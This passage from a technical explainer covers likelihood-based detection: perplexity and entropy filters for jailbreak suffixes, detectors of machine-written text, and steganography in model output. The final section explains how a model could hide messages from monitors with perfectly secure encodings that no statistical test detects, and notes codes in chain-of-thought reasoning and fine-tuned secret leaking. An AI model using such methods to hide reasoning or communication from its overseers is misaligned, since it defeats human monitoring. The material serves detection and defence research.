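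Strings made by GCG-style programs aren't truly random, but they are close enough for the perplexity test to work. The same paper tested 128 such strings used as "fingerprints", secret prompts that let a model's owner recognise a stolen copy. Perplexity under a small Llama model separated them almost perfectly from real users' questions. A thief could use this filter to keep the stolen copy from responding when the owner checks it. The test's optimality doesn't extend to fluent attacks, which are hard to tell from normal text. The best test for those would need a model of how attackers write.

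The filter also increases the computation an attacker needs. Jain and colleagues argue that defenders should measure attackers by their computing budget. GCG already needs at least 100,000 times as much computation as comparable attacks on image classifiers, so a defence that multiplies that amount is useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. This is a good argument for using the filter against people who generate attacks by machine, but it has little force for someone who pastes in a public jailbreak, which takes no computation to create and already passes the filter.

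Most newer defences assess meaning more directly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, describes a shift from perplexity checks to classifiers of harmful content, and more recently to language models that reason about what the user is trying to get.

### Tracking entropy along the prompt

Machine-generated fluent suffixes fall between gibberish and human-written jailbreaks. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Mohammed Alshaalan and Miguel Rodrigues describe CPD Online, a detector that looks for a lasting change partway through a prompt.

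The detector uses next-token entropy, the average surprisal of the next token under the model's own probabilities. The model can compute this before the token appears. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that high entropy helps an attacker because there are more plausible tokens to choose from. A program that searches for a fluent attack may therefore produce text with a long run of raised entropy.

To set a baseline, the detector measures the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every conversation. It takes the median and a measure of spread, which is 1.4826 times the median distance from that median. For each token in the user's message, it then computes

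z = (entropy − median) / spread

new total = old total + z, or 0 if that sum is negative

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The statistician E. S. Page published this kind of running total, known as CUSUM, in 1954. Here is an invented example with a median of 2 bits, a spread of 1 bit and a threshold of 5:

| Token | Entropy | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 bits | +1.0 | 1.0 |
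| 2 | 1.5 bits | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 bits | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 (suffix begins) | 3.2 bits | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 bits | +1.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3.4 bits | +1.4 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 2.8 bits | +0.8 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 3.1 bits | +1.1 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No single token in the suffix differs much from token 1, but together they push the total over the threshold. In ordinary text, the entropy moves above and below the baseline, so the total keeps returning to zero. The last zero before an alarm also provides an estimate of where the suffix began, here token 4.

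#### The test on prompts of matched perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six open-weight chatbots, using 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five attack programs. They also sampled 1,012 harmless prompts from a multilingual set of questions and a collection of instructions, choosing prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. This deliberately made whole-prompt perplexity useless for detection, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is guessing. The table compares CPD Online with the best windowed perplexity filter for each chatbot.

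| Chatbot | F1, windowed | F1, CPD Online | AUROC, windowed | AUROC, CPD Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

A detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.67 here, because half the prompts are attacks. CPD Online improves on that baseline by about twice as much as the windowed filter does on LLaMA-2-7B, but it has no real advantage over the windowed filter on Vicuna-7B.

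The running total seems to matter more to the method's success than entropy does. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues added up each token's surprisal instead of its entropy, F1 on LLaMA-2-7B rose from 0.82 to 0.87. Looking for a single extreme token gave an F1 of only 0.73 with surprisal and 0.70 with entropy. The fluent suffixes did affect surprisal, but too weakly for an average or a short window to detect reliably. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

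#### Where the detector falls short

CPD Online's advantage over windowed perplexity disappears on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one attack program out when setting the threshold, then tested on that program's suffixes, CPD Online's F1 averaged 0.45 to 0.49, against 0.47 to 0.51 for the windowed filter. Both scores are low partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. The comparison slightly favoured the windowed filter, which could use whichever window size did best each time.

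False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In a separate test on LLaMA-2-7B, where attacks and harmless prompts again had matched perplexities, the detector caught 84% of attacks but also flagged 29% of harmless prompts. At that rate, it would raise about 290,000 false alarms a day on a million daily prompts, nearly all of them harmless. When the harmless prompts had about three times the perplexity of the attacks, the detector flagged 18% of them, while a windowed filter flagged 99%.

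The detector looks more useful as a first stage. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used it to decide which of 17,297 prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content. This avoided 42% of the calls, compared with 18% for the best windowed filter. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, but fewer of the flags were false.

CPD Online needs access to the model's token probabilities, and its developers designed it only for machine-made suffixes to a user's message. They warn that attackers may learn to keep entropy steady, which would leave no drift for its running total to detect, but they didn't test such an attack. Pratap and colleagues applied the same kind of running total to harmfulness scores in 6,000 conversations where the attacker split a harmful goal across several innocent-looking turns. It raised an alarm in 12% of the successful jailbreaks and 15%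 of the other conversations.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, read next-token predictions from a model's middle layers and measured how their entropy changed along the prompt. Their best trend measure separated harmful requests from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.94 on a Llama model and a Qwen model, and 0.76 on a Gemma model. Entropy tended to fall along harmful prompts in the Llama and Qwen models and to rise in Gemma, so a defender would have to learn the direction for each model. They didn't compare the measure with prompt length, which may explain part of the result.

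Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. The AUROC dropped to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, so the measure tended to rank the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. They conclude that the measure reflects a prompt's structure rather than its harmfulness.

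## Detecting machine-written text by its likelihood

Detectors of machine-written text usually treat low perplexity under a language model as a sign that a machine wrote the text, whereas prompt filters treat high perplexity as suspicious.

Human and machine text can differ greatly in likelihood. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, used GPT-2 to score answers that people and chatbots had written to the same questions. The median perplexity was 44 for people and 11 for ChatGPT, or about 5.5 and 3.5 bits per token. On a second set of questions, it was 40 for people and 18 for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight chatbot.

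### Why chatbot text is easier to predict

A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so its probabilities reflect how people in general continue a sentence. An individual writer chooses words to suit a particular meaning, and these often aren't the most common ones. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is why machines favour probable words more than individual writers do.

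The settings used to generate text add to the effect. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Tokens drawn directly from these probabilities have an average surprisal of 1.30 bits. Baidya and colleagues ran Mistral-7B at a temperature of 0.7. In this example, that setting would change the probabilities to about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05 and lower the average surprisal, still measured with the original probabilities, to 1.13 bits. The researchers also sampled only from the most probable tokens that together reach 90% probability, which would remove the third token and lower the average to 1.01 bits.

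Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, narrows the range of likely text further. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, point out that developers train assistants on examples chosen to be polished, structured and popular with raters. Other models can also predict the assistants' text easily, probably because they were trained on much of the same web data.

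### Plain perplexity and the missing prompt

The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. In Baidya and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.93 across five small models used to measure perplexity. The largest GPT-2 has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it was slightly worse at detecting ChatGPT's answers and only slightly better at detecting Mistral's. Even at the best threshold, the detectors misclassified between 11% and 18% of texts.

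One reason for these errors is that a detector usually doesn't see the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply was natural given the request, but without the request its perplexity was well above the average for human text. A detector that used only a perplexity threshold would therefore have classified it as human-written. To avoid this error, detectors need to estimate how surprising a text on a given subject should be.

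### Probability curvature

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) estimates whether a model wrote a text by altering it slightly and measuring how its probability changes. If a model chose the words because they were probable, small changes should usually make the text less probable, whereas changes to a human's text could make it more or less probable.

DetectGPT hides random two-word stretches until it has covered 15% of the words, and has a second model fill the gaps. It does this about 100 times and computes

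discrepancy = log₂ p(original) − average log₂ p(altered version)

where p is the probability under the model suspected of writing the text. In terms of surprisal, this is the altered versions' average minus the original's. If a text has a surprisal of 300 bits and its altered versions average 330, the discrepancy is 30 bits. A human text at 400 bits might have altered versions that average 402, for a discrepancy of only 2. DetectGPT also divides by the standard deviation of the altered versions' scores.

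A large discrepancy means the original text is near a local peak of probability. Mitchell and colleagues call this negative curvature, as at the top of a hill, while Bao and colleagues call it positive. On news articles written by five models, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for plain log-probability. On stories the gain was smaller, from 0.95 to 0.97.

Those tests scored text with the same model that wrote it, which is often impossible with a commercial chatbot. When Bao and colleagues used substitute models to score text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, DetectGPT's AUROC was only 0.72. Their faster method, Fast-DetectGPT, reached 0.93.

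Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text as it is and considers alternative tokens at each position, given the actual words before it. One pass through the model provides all the probabilities it needs. With a single model, the score is

curvature = (expected surprisal − actual surprisal) / standard deviation

The score is the number of standard deviations by which a text's surprisal falls below its expected surprisal, which is the sum of the model's next-token entropies along the text. If the expected surprisal is 600 bits, the actual surprisal is 540 bits, and the standard deviation is 20 bits, the score is 3. Bao and colleagues found that machine-written text typically scored around 3 and human-written text around 0. Their method took four minutes on a task that took DetectGPT 22 hours.

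If a program samples every token from exactly the scoring model's probabilities, actual and expected surprisal are equal on average, and the text scores around 0, like human writing. A score of 3 therefore requires the program to choose high-probability tokens more often than those probabilities would produce, which can result from a low temperature or post-training.

### The Binoculars score

Hans and colleagues use two similar models to estimate how surprising a text should be. Call them A and B. At each position, both assign probabilities to every possible next token. Then

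log-perplexity = average over positions of −log₂ A(actual token)

cross-perplexity = average over positions of Σ B(v) × −log₂ A(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / cross-perplexity

The cross-perplexity is the average surprisal, under A, of next tokens sampled from B. (The paper's printed formula swaps A and B, but the paper's description and default settings match this definition.) For example, suppose A gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and B gives each of them 1/4. The expected surprisal at that position is the average of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, or 2.25 bits. If the text continues with the first token, the actual surprisal is 1 bit.

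These invented averages for whole texts show how the ratio handles the capybara:

| Text | Log-perplexity | Cross-perplexity | Binoculars score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on an ordinary subject | 2.4 bits | 3.2 bits | 0.75 |
| Chatbot on the capybara | 3.9 bits | 5.2 bits | 0.75 |
| Person on an ordinary subject | 3.5 bits | 3.5 bits | 1.00 |

A plain threshold of 3 bits would classify the capybara passage as human-written. Binoculars flags text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written, so it flags both chatbot texts but not the human one. The real capybara passage scored 0.73.

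The correction works because once a text has mentioned a capybara and astrophysics, both models' predictions of what comes next become less certain, which raises the expected surprisal. It can't fully correct for the first appearance of "capybara", which may be improbable given the text before it. A very short machine-written text with one unexpected word could still be classified as human-written.

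When Fast-DetectGPT uses two models, it subtracts the same two quantities that Binoculars divides. Comparing a large model's log-probability with a small one's, without the expected surprisal, seems to work much less well. Baidya and colleagues found that this comparison had an AUROC of 0.50 on ChatGPT's answers, no better than guessing, and 0.69 on Mistral's.

In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) shuffle a text's sentences and compare its perplexity before and after. They found that perplexity varied less among machine texts than among human texts before shuffling, but more afterwards.

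### Trained detectors and frontier models as judges

The main alternatives to perplexity detectors are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine text, which are weaker on unfamiliar material. In Baidya and colleagues' benchmark, trained classifiers had AUROCs above 0.99 on the kind of text they were trained on, but one based on DeBERTa fell to about 0.50 on a different set of questions and answers. The perplexity detectors needed no training and performed about the same on both sets. The benchmark's machine text came from ChatGPT-3.5 and small open-weight models, so its scores are little evidence of how well either method detects text from the chatbots people use now.

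Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are also classifiers, trained on much more data. As of November 2026, general-purpose frontier models can match them. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. Across 24 datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, and flagged 0.01% of human ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer. On a smaller sample, accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

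These judges answer a question about the text rather than compare a likelihood with a threshold. They can also quote the passages that led to the answer, which gives an accused writer something to dispute. Specialised detectors are also no longer cheaper. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. A likelihood score from GPT-2 is still far cheaper than either, which may matter for screening billions of web pages.

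### Machine origin or assistant style?

Detectors often flag a base model's output less readily than a chatbot's, which suggests that they don't recognise machine origin itself. Anand and colleagues gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings from human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, essays and news articles, and compared continuations of similar length.

| Detector | Base-model text flagged | Post-trained text flagged |
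|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

Anand and colleagues had screened out garbled base-model text, so the base models didn't pass as human just by writing badly. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, where models continued a single human-written sentence. Pangram gave text from the base version of Llama-3-8B a 98.8% probability of human authorship, compared with 17.1% for the post-trained version.

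Anand and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged each model's activations before and after post-training, took the difference, and removed that component while the post-trained model wrote. For eight of the 11 models, the share of texts Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. Removing randomly chosen components had no such effect. This is strong evidence that Pangram responds to something post-training adds.

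The evidence is less complete for likelihood scores, since Pangram and GPTZero are trained classifiers. Binoculars also flagged fewer texts after the removal for ten of the 11 models. This is consistent with its formula, under which text drawn from model B's unaltered probabilities should score about 1, the same as typical human text. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that didn't flag post-trained text more often than base-model text, but Anand and colleagues consider it unreliable because it also flagged more human text than the others did.

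A detector of assistant style may be good enough for a teacher, since students mostly use chatbots. It is less suitable for a platform looking for automated accounts, because their operators can choose a base model. It can also wrongly flag human writing. Hans and colleagues describe Binoculars as predicting how likely it is that a similar language model *could* have generated a text. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the machine range, which is correct by that standard because models have memorised it. Three of the 11 famous texts they tried fell on the machine side of the threshold.

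### False accusations

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence of unfair accusations. It tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

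Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. Making the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's raised their perplexity and cut their false-positive rate to 12%. Simplifying the American essays raised their false-positive rate to 57%. A limited vocabulary therefore seems to explain much of the gap. The result also means that a student could avoid being flagged by having ChatGPT enrich an essay's vocabulary.

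Most of those detectors relied on GPT-2, and the samples were small. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, had a far larger collection, with about 105,000 documents that non-native writers had sent to a professional editing service before ChatGPT existed. (One of the researchers works for the service.) The share flagged as machine-written depended almost entirely on the detector:

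| Detector | Human documents flagged |
|---|---|
| Plain log-likelihood | 99.8% |
| RoBERTa (trained classifier) | 93.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% |
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 16.7% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% |

A detector that flags 99.8% of human documents has a badly set threshold, and Park and colleagues warn that these rates depend on the thresholds they chose. Those thresholds probably also explain much of the gap between Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, since the two formulas are so similar. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't measure bias against non-native ones. It does show that a downloaded detector can flag nearly all human documents if its threshold isn't checked on local writing.

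The newest commercial detectors and frontier models used as judges do much better. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 trusted human texts in English, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Pangram's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 30 false accusations per 100,000 human-written essays. On recent news articles that Pangram labelled human, frontier models flagged between 0.5% and 5%, but nobody knows how many of the flagged articles were written by people.

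A detector's false-positive rate also depends on how a school interprets its labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false-positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" labels as AI use and accepting lower-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. The chance of at least one false flag also rises with the number of essays an applicant submits, just as it rises with the number of windows a prompt is split into.

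Differences in perplexity don't always explain why a detector flags one group's writing more often than another's. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran an old trained detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. Posts with lower perplexity were flagged more often, yet the posts from autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average.

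### What light AI editing does to the score

A light edit barely changes a score that averages over the whole text. Suppose a person writes 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 5.5 bits, and a chatbot then replaces 20 of them, lowering the surprisal at each from 8 bits to 3. If the other tokens' surprisals stay the same, the average falls by 0.1 bits to 5.4, still far from the 3.5 bits of a typical ChatGPT answer in Baidya and colleagues' tests.

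Whether a detector *should* flag such a text depends on the definition of AI writing. Desai and colleagues counted any text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a dataset where the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram requires more editing before it labels a text AI-assisted. Under the stricter definition, the best frontier models recognised AI prose in 77% to 81% of texts based on a person's ideas and in at least 95% of entirely AI-generated texts.

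Heavier rewriting can raise or lower a likelihood score. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked three frontier models to revise 300 personal stories. All three used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), fewer first-person pronouns, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced these changes by about a third but didn't reverse them. Van Nuenen didn't measure likelihood, and the net effect on it is hard to guess. Function words are usually easy to predict, so removing them may raise the average surprisal, while replacing an unusual phrase with a conventional one lowers it. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, asking for richer vocabulary raised perplexity and asking for simpler vocabulary lowered it.

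Human editing can also make one detector more likely to flag a text and another less likely to. After native speakers edited the documents in Park and colleagues' collection, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 31.6% of them, up from 25.2%, while MAGE flagged 7.6%, down from 16.7%.

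## Detecting hidden messages in model output

Steganography means hiding a message (the payload) inside ordinary-looking text (the cover). It matters for AI safety because people supervise language models largely by reading their output. A model that could hide messages in its output could pass information to another model, or to a later step of its own reasoning, without a monitor noticing.

Likelihood can't reliably reveal hidden messages. Some clumsy codes raise a text's surprisal, but a well-made code doesn't change it at all, even though the payload takes up bits and surprisal is measured in bits.

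### The prisoners and the warden

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) starts from a puzzle about two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who are planning an escape. They may exchange letters, but a warden reads every one and will move them to a stricter prison at the first sign of a hidden message. The warden knows how Alice hides messages but doesn't know the secret key she shares with Bob.

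The warden has to decide which of two sources produced a letter. Call the probabilities of innocent letters P and the probabilities of letters with hidden messages S. Cachin measures Alice's security by the KL divergence between them:

D(P ‖ S) = average over innocent letters of log₂ [P(letter) / S(letter)]

If the divergence is zero, the two sources are identical and the system is perfectly secure. Otherwise, the divergence limits how well any warden can do. For a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner, the share of hidden messages missed is at least 2 to the power of minus the divergence:

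| KL divergence per letter | Hidden messages missed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 100% |
| 0.1 bits | 93% |
| 1 bit | 50% |
| 5 bits | 3% |

Small differences add up if Alice keeps writing. If her letters are independent and each has a divergence of 0.1 bits, 100 letters have a total divergence of 10 bits, and the minimum share missed falls to 0.1%.

The best test for hidden messages uses both a text's probability under the distribution of ordinary model output (P) and its probability under the distribution of output that carries hidden messages (S). A perplexity score uses only P, so it can fail to detect hidden messages even when P and S differ.

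Cachin also warns that the result depends on the accuracy of the model of innocent letters. A message encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message) looks exactly like random digits. If prisoners normally sent each other random digits, this would be perfect steganography, but no real warden would let such a letter through.

### Four equally likely tokens

Suppose a language model gives each of four next tokens a probability of 1/4. To sample one, a program can draw two random bits and let 00 stand for the first token, 01 for the second, 10 for the third and 11 for the fourth.

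Suppose the program uses two bits of an encrypted message instead. Without the key, encrypted bits look like coin tosses, so each token still appears a quarter of the time. Bob has the key and the same model, so he can work out which bits led to each token and decrypt them.

The KL divergence between the two ways of choosing is zero. Either way, the chosen token has a surprisal of 2 bits. The same goes for any score that someone could calculate from the text, including perplexity, the Binoculars ratio and a running total of entropy. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, state the general point: if hiding a message leaves the distribution of texts exactly as it was, no statistical test can reliably detect it. A better measuring model doesn't help. (If Alice uses an ordinary cipher rather than a one-time pad, this holds only for wardens who can't break the cipher.)

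A hidden message need not add bits to the output, because it can replace the two bits of randomness that ordinary sampling already produces at this position.

Perplexity can fail to reveal a hidden message even when a simple count of tokens would detect it. Suppose Alice uses the same scheme but doesn't encrypt her message, and 00 makes up 40% of its bit pairs while the other three make up 20% each. The first token then appears too often, and the KL divergence is 0.07 bits per token. A warden who counts the first token in 100 such choices and flags any count of 33 or more would catch about 94% of Alice's messages and falsely accuse about 4% of innocent writers. But every token still has a surprisal of 2 bits under the model, so the perplexity is 4 with or without a message.

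Real next-token probabilities are rarely equal. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) includes a theorem that, in general, a way of encoding messages is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling is a joint probability distribution over encrypted messages and texts that preserves the probability distribution of each. In the four-token example, the coupling pairs each two-bit string with one token.

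The amount of text needed to hide a message depends on the source's entropy. A model reciting the alphabet can hide almost nothing because its output has almost no entropy, while a model writing a story can hide much more. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that, for sources with limited memory, the number of perfectly hidden bits can approach the entropy of the text. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports a method for language models that uses around 100% of the available entropy with zero KL divergence.

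These results apply to a warden who sees only the text. Someone who runs the model and knows its sampling seed can replay the random choices and check whether the output matches. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) is based on this idea.

### Traces of rounding

The proofs of perfect security treat probabilities as exact, but computers round them, so a program that implements a perfectly secure scheme may produce text with a slightly wrong distribution. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cao, Wang and Hu that looks for these "finite-precision artifacts" through "low-probability vanishing", a phrase from that work's title.

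Very improbable tokens may disappear from output that carries a hidden message. For example, suppose the program that hides the message stores probabilities in steps of 1/65,536, so any token far less probable than that rounds to zero and never appears. If all such tokens together have a probability of 0.1%, ordinary sampling would produce one about every 1,000 tokens. A single 1,000-token text without any proves nothing, because ordinary sampling produces such a text 37% of the time. For 10,000 tokens, that chance falls to about one in 22,000.

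The warden looks for a lack of surprising tokens over a long stretch of output, which barely changes the average surprisal. The warden also needs to know how text without a hidden message is sampled. Many programs discard improbable tokens when generating text, as Baidya and colleagues did in their detection tests, so ordinary output from those programs would also lack surprising tokens.

*STEALTH* (2026) notes that running a model with 16-bit numbers, or compressing its weights to 8 or 4 bits, systematically changes its probabilities. A warden who scores text with a slightly different copy of the model could mistake that difference for a trace of steganography. Rounding errors also depend on how each program is written, so success against one program is weak evidence of success against another.

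### A claim that hidden messages add complexity

Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, argues that hiding a message must leave a mark on the text itself. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a text. An encoder rewrites a cover so that it carries a payload and keeps its meaning. The rewritten text is called the stegotext, and the theorem is

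K(stegotext) ≥ K(cover) + K(payload) − O(log n)

Here *n* is the combined length of the cover and the stegotext, and O(log n) is an error term that grows no faster than a constant times the logarithm of *n*. If the theorem were true, hiding 1,000 random bits in a text would lengthen its shortest description by nearly 1,000 bits, no matter how the encoder spread them through the text.

The theorem needs a definition of "the same meaning". Shportko's definition requires a string, the semantic description, from which a program of some small fixed size can print the cover and another can print the stegotext. The proof then runs as follows:

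1. The receiver's program extracts the payload from the stegotext.
2. The semantic description can be recovered from the stegotext, and the cover from the semantic description.
3. The stegotext therefore yields both the cover and the payload. The encoder turns that pair back into the stegotext, so the pair and the stegotext have the same complexity, up to the error term.
4. The payload was chosen independently of the cover, so the complexity of the pair is K(cover) + K(payload), again up to the error term.

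The second step of the proof doesn't follow from the definition. The definition supplies a short program that produces the stegotext from the semantic description, but the proof needs a short program that does the reverse, which may not exist. For example, a short program can extract the first sentence of an encyclopaedia, but rebuilding the whole encyclopaedia from that sentence would take a long one.

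The gap makes the theorem false as stated. The definition allows the semantic description to be the cover concatenated with the stegotext, in which case any two texts have the same meaning. An encoder could then discard the cover and send only the payload. This would satisfy all of Shportko's conditions, but the stegotext's complexity would be only K(payload).

#### Repairing the proof

One could add the missing step as an assumption. In one version, the semantic description can be recovered from either text. A program only a few bits long could then get from the cover to the semantic description, then to the stegotext, and finally to the payload. Since the payload is unrelated to the cover, it can be only a few bits long itself, so this version of the assumption rules out any sizeable payload.

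If the semantic description can instead be recovered from the stegotext alone, the proof works, but its conclusion nearly restates its assumption. A text from which someone can recover both the cover and the payload must contain at least as much information as the two together. Real receivers don't need the cover. Bob wants only the escape plan, and in the four-token example Alice never had a cover.

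A warden would struggle to use even a correct theorem that compares the stegotext with one particular cover, because the warden never sees that cover. It is more useful to compare the stegotext with innocent texts in general. Where the model chooses at random among four roughly equally likely tokens, honest output takes about two bits per token to describe, because random choices can't be compressed. Output with an encrypted payload takes about the same number.

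#### From complexity to a Binoculars score

Because no program can compute K, Shportko uses the Binoculars score (actual surprisal divided by expected surprisal) instead. To relate the score to K, Shportko assumes that the measuring model's surprisal per token is close to K per token for every text, and that the cover and the stegotext have the same number of tokens and nearly the same expected surprisal.

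The first assumption requires the model to be extremely accurate. Shportko's experiment hides 3 bits in each sentence, or 0.15 bits per token in a 20-token sentence. The model's surprisal would therefore have to be within 0.075 bits per token of the shortest possible description to guarantee that the payload stands out. The last assumption is also doubtful, because an unusual word raises the expected surprisal of what follows, as in the capybara example.

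### The colour experiment

Shportko tested the prediction with a code of eight colours, each of which takes 3 bits to specify. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each sentence of a passage to suggest a colour without naming it. For red, "The project was finally completed after months of effort" became a sentence about "months of bloodshed and effort". A separate model then read each sentence and guessed its colour.

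Each of the 300 passages had one to six sentences from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Shportko also had a model paraphrase the encoded passages to disrupt the code, then scored both versions with Binoculars.

| | Encoded | Encoded, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Colours guessed correctly | 95.7% | 54.8% |
| Estimated capacity | 39 bits per kilobyte | 14 bits per kilobyte |
| Mean Binoculars score | 1.649 | 1.338 |
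| Standard deviation | 1.230 | 0.728 |

A paired t-test gave t = 5.11, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with 300 pairs, that value corresponds to an average shift of only about 0.3 standard deviations. The score fell after paraphrasing in 63.3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A warden would do worse, having only one text and no paired version to compare it with. If the scores were normally distributed, the means and standard deviations in the table would give an AUROC of about 0.59.

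The more basic problem is that Shportko never scored the original sentences, and the paraphrased passages are a poor substitute for them. A model could still identify more than half of the colours hidden in the paraphrases, against 12.5% by guessing, so they weren't free of hidden messages. Paraphrasing may also lower the score by itself, since chatbots tend to replace unusual phrases with more predictable ones. Scoring the original sentences, and then paraphrases of them, would separate the effect of the code from the effect of paraphrasing.

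The scores look odd because text written by Claude averaged well above the typical human score of about 1, and one passage reached 14.6. Some passages were only one sentence long, which may have made the scores erratic.

The payloads, at most 18 bits per passage, were also too small to test the theorem. If each version has 500 characters stored at 8 bits each, log₂ *n* is 13 before it is multiplied by the unknown constant in the error term. Even if the theorem were true, it would guarantee little or no increase in complexity for such a passage.

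The experiment is still reasonable evidence that awkward codes can affect likelihood. "Bloodshed" is a strange word in a sentence about finishing a project. Shportko also cites an earlier test with acrostics, in which the first letters spell out the message. The effect on Binoculars in that test was 2.23 standard deviations. An acrostic writer often has to pass over the natural word because it starts with the wrong letter.

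### What innocent reasoning looks like

Cachin's warden knows the distribution of innocent letters, but someone monitoring a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) has no such reference distribution. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting one would be circular, because it would require already being able to tell innocent reasoning from steganographic reasoning.

Another model's reasoning may not be a useful reference for detecting hidden messages, because ordinary reasoning varies widely between models and training methods. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, sometimes wrote strange strings of words in its reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues say that nobody can tell whether these were harmless habits or an attempted code. A judge who looks for odd passages could flag harmless side effects of training and miss a code that reads normally.

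Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, creates a similar problem. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studied models fine-tuned to leak secrets from their prompts. The models' perplexity and KL divergence from the original model rose, but stayed within the range that heavy fine-tuning normally produces. An auditor comparing a fine-tuned model with its original would expect to find a difference whether or not the model had been trained to leak secrets.

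Westphal and colleagues also calculate that a model could hide 10 bits per token at a KL divergence of only 0.038 bits, which seems far too low. They assume that the token needed to encode the message is always the model's second most probable token, with a probability of 0.3. But hiding 10 bits per token requires 1,024 equally likely groups of tokens, and the two most probable tokens can belong to at most two of them. The message would nearly always require a much less probable token. The paper's broader argument doesn't depend on this example, since the fine-tuned models already show that a shift in probabilities is ambiguous.

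Examining the models' internal states worked better. Small classifiers (probes) trained on the final layer could usually recover the hidden bits with 95% to 100% accuracy in the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% in the original ones. Using these probes requires access to the model's internal states and knowledge of how the code assigns tokens to bits.

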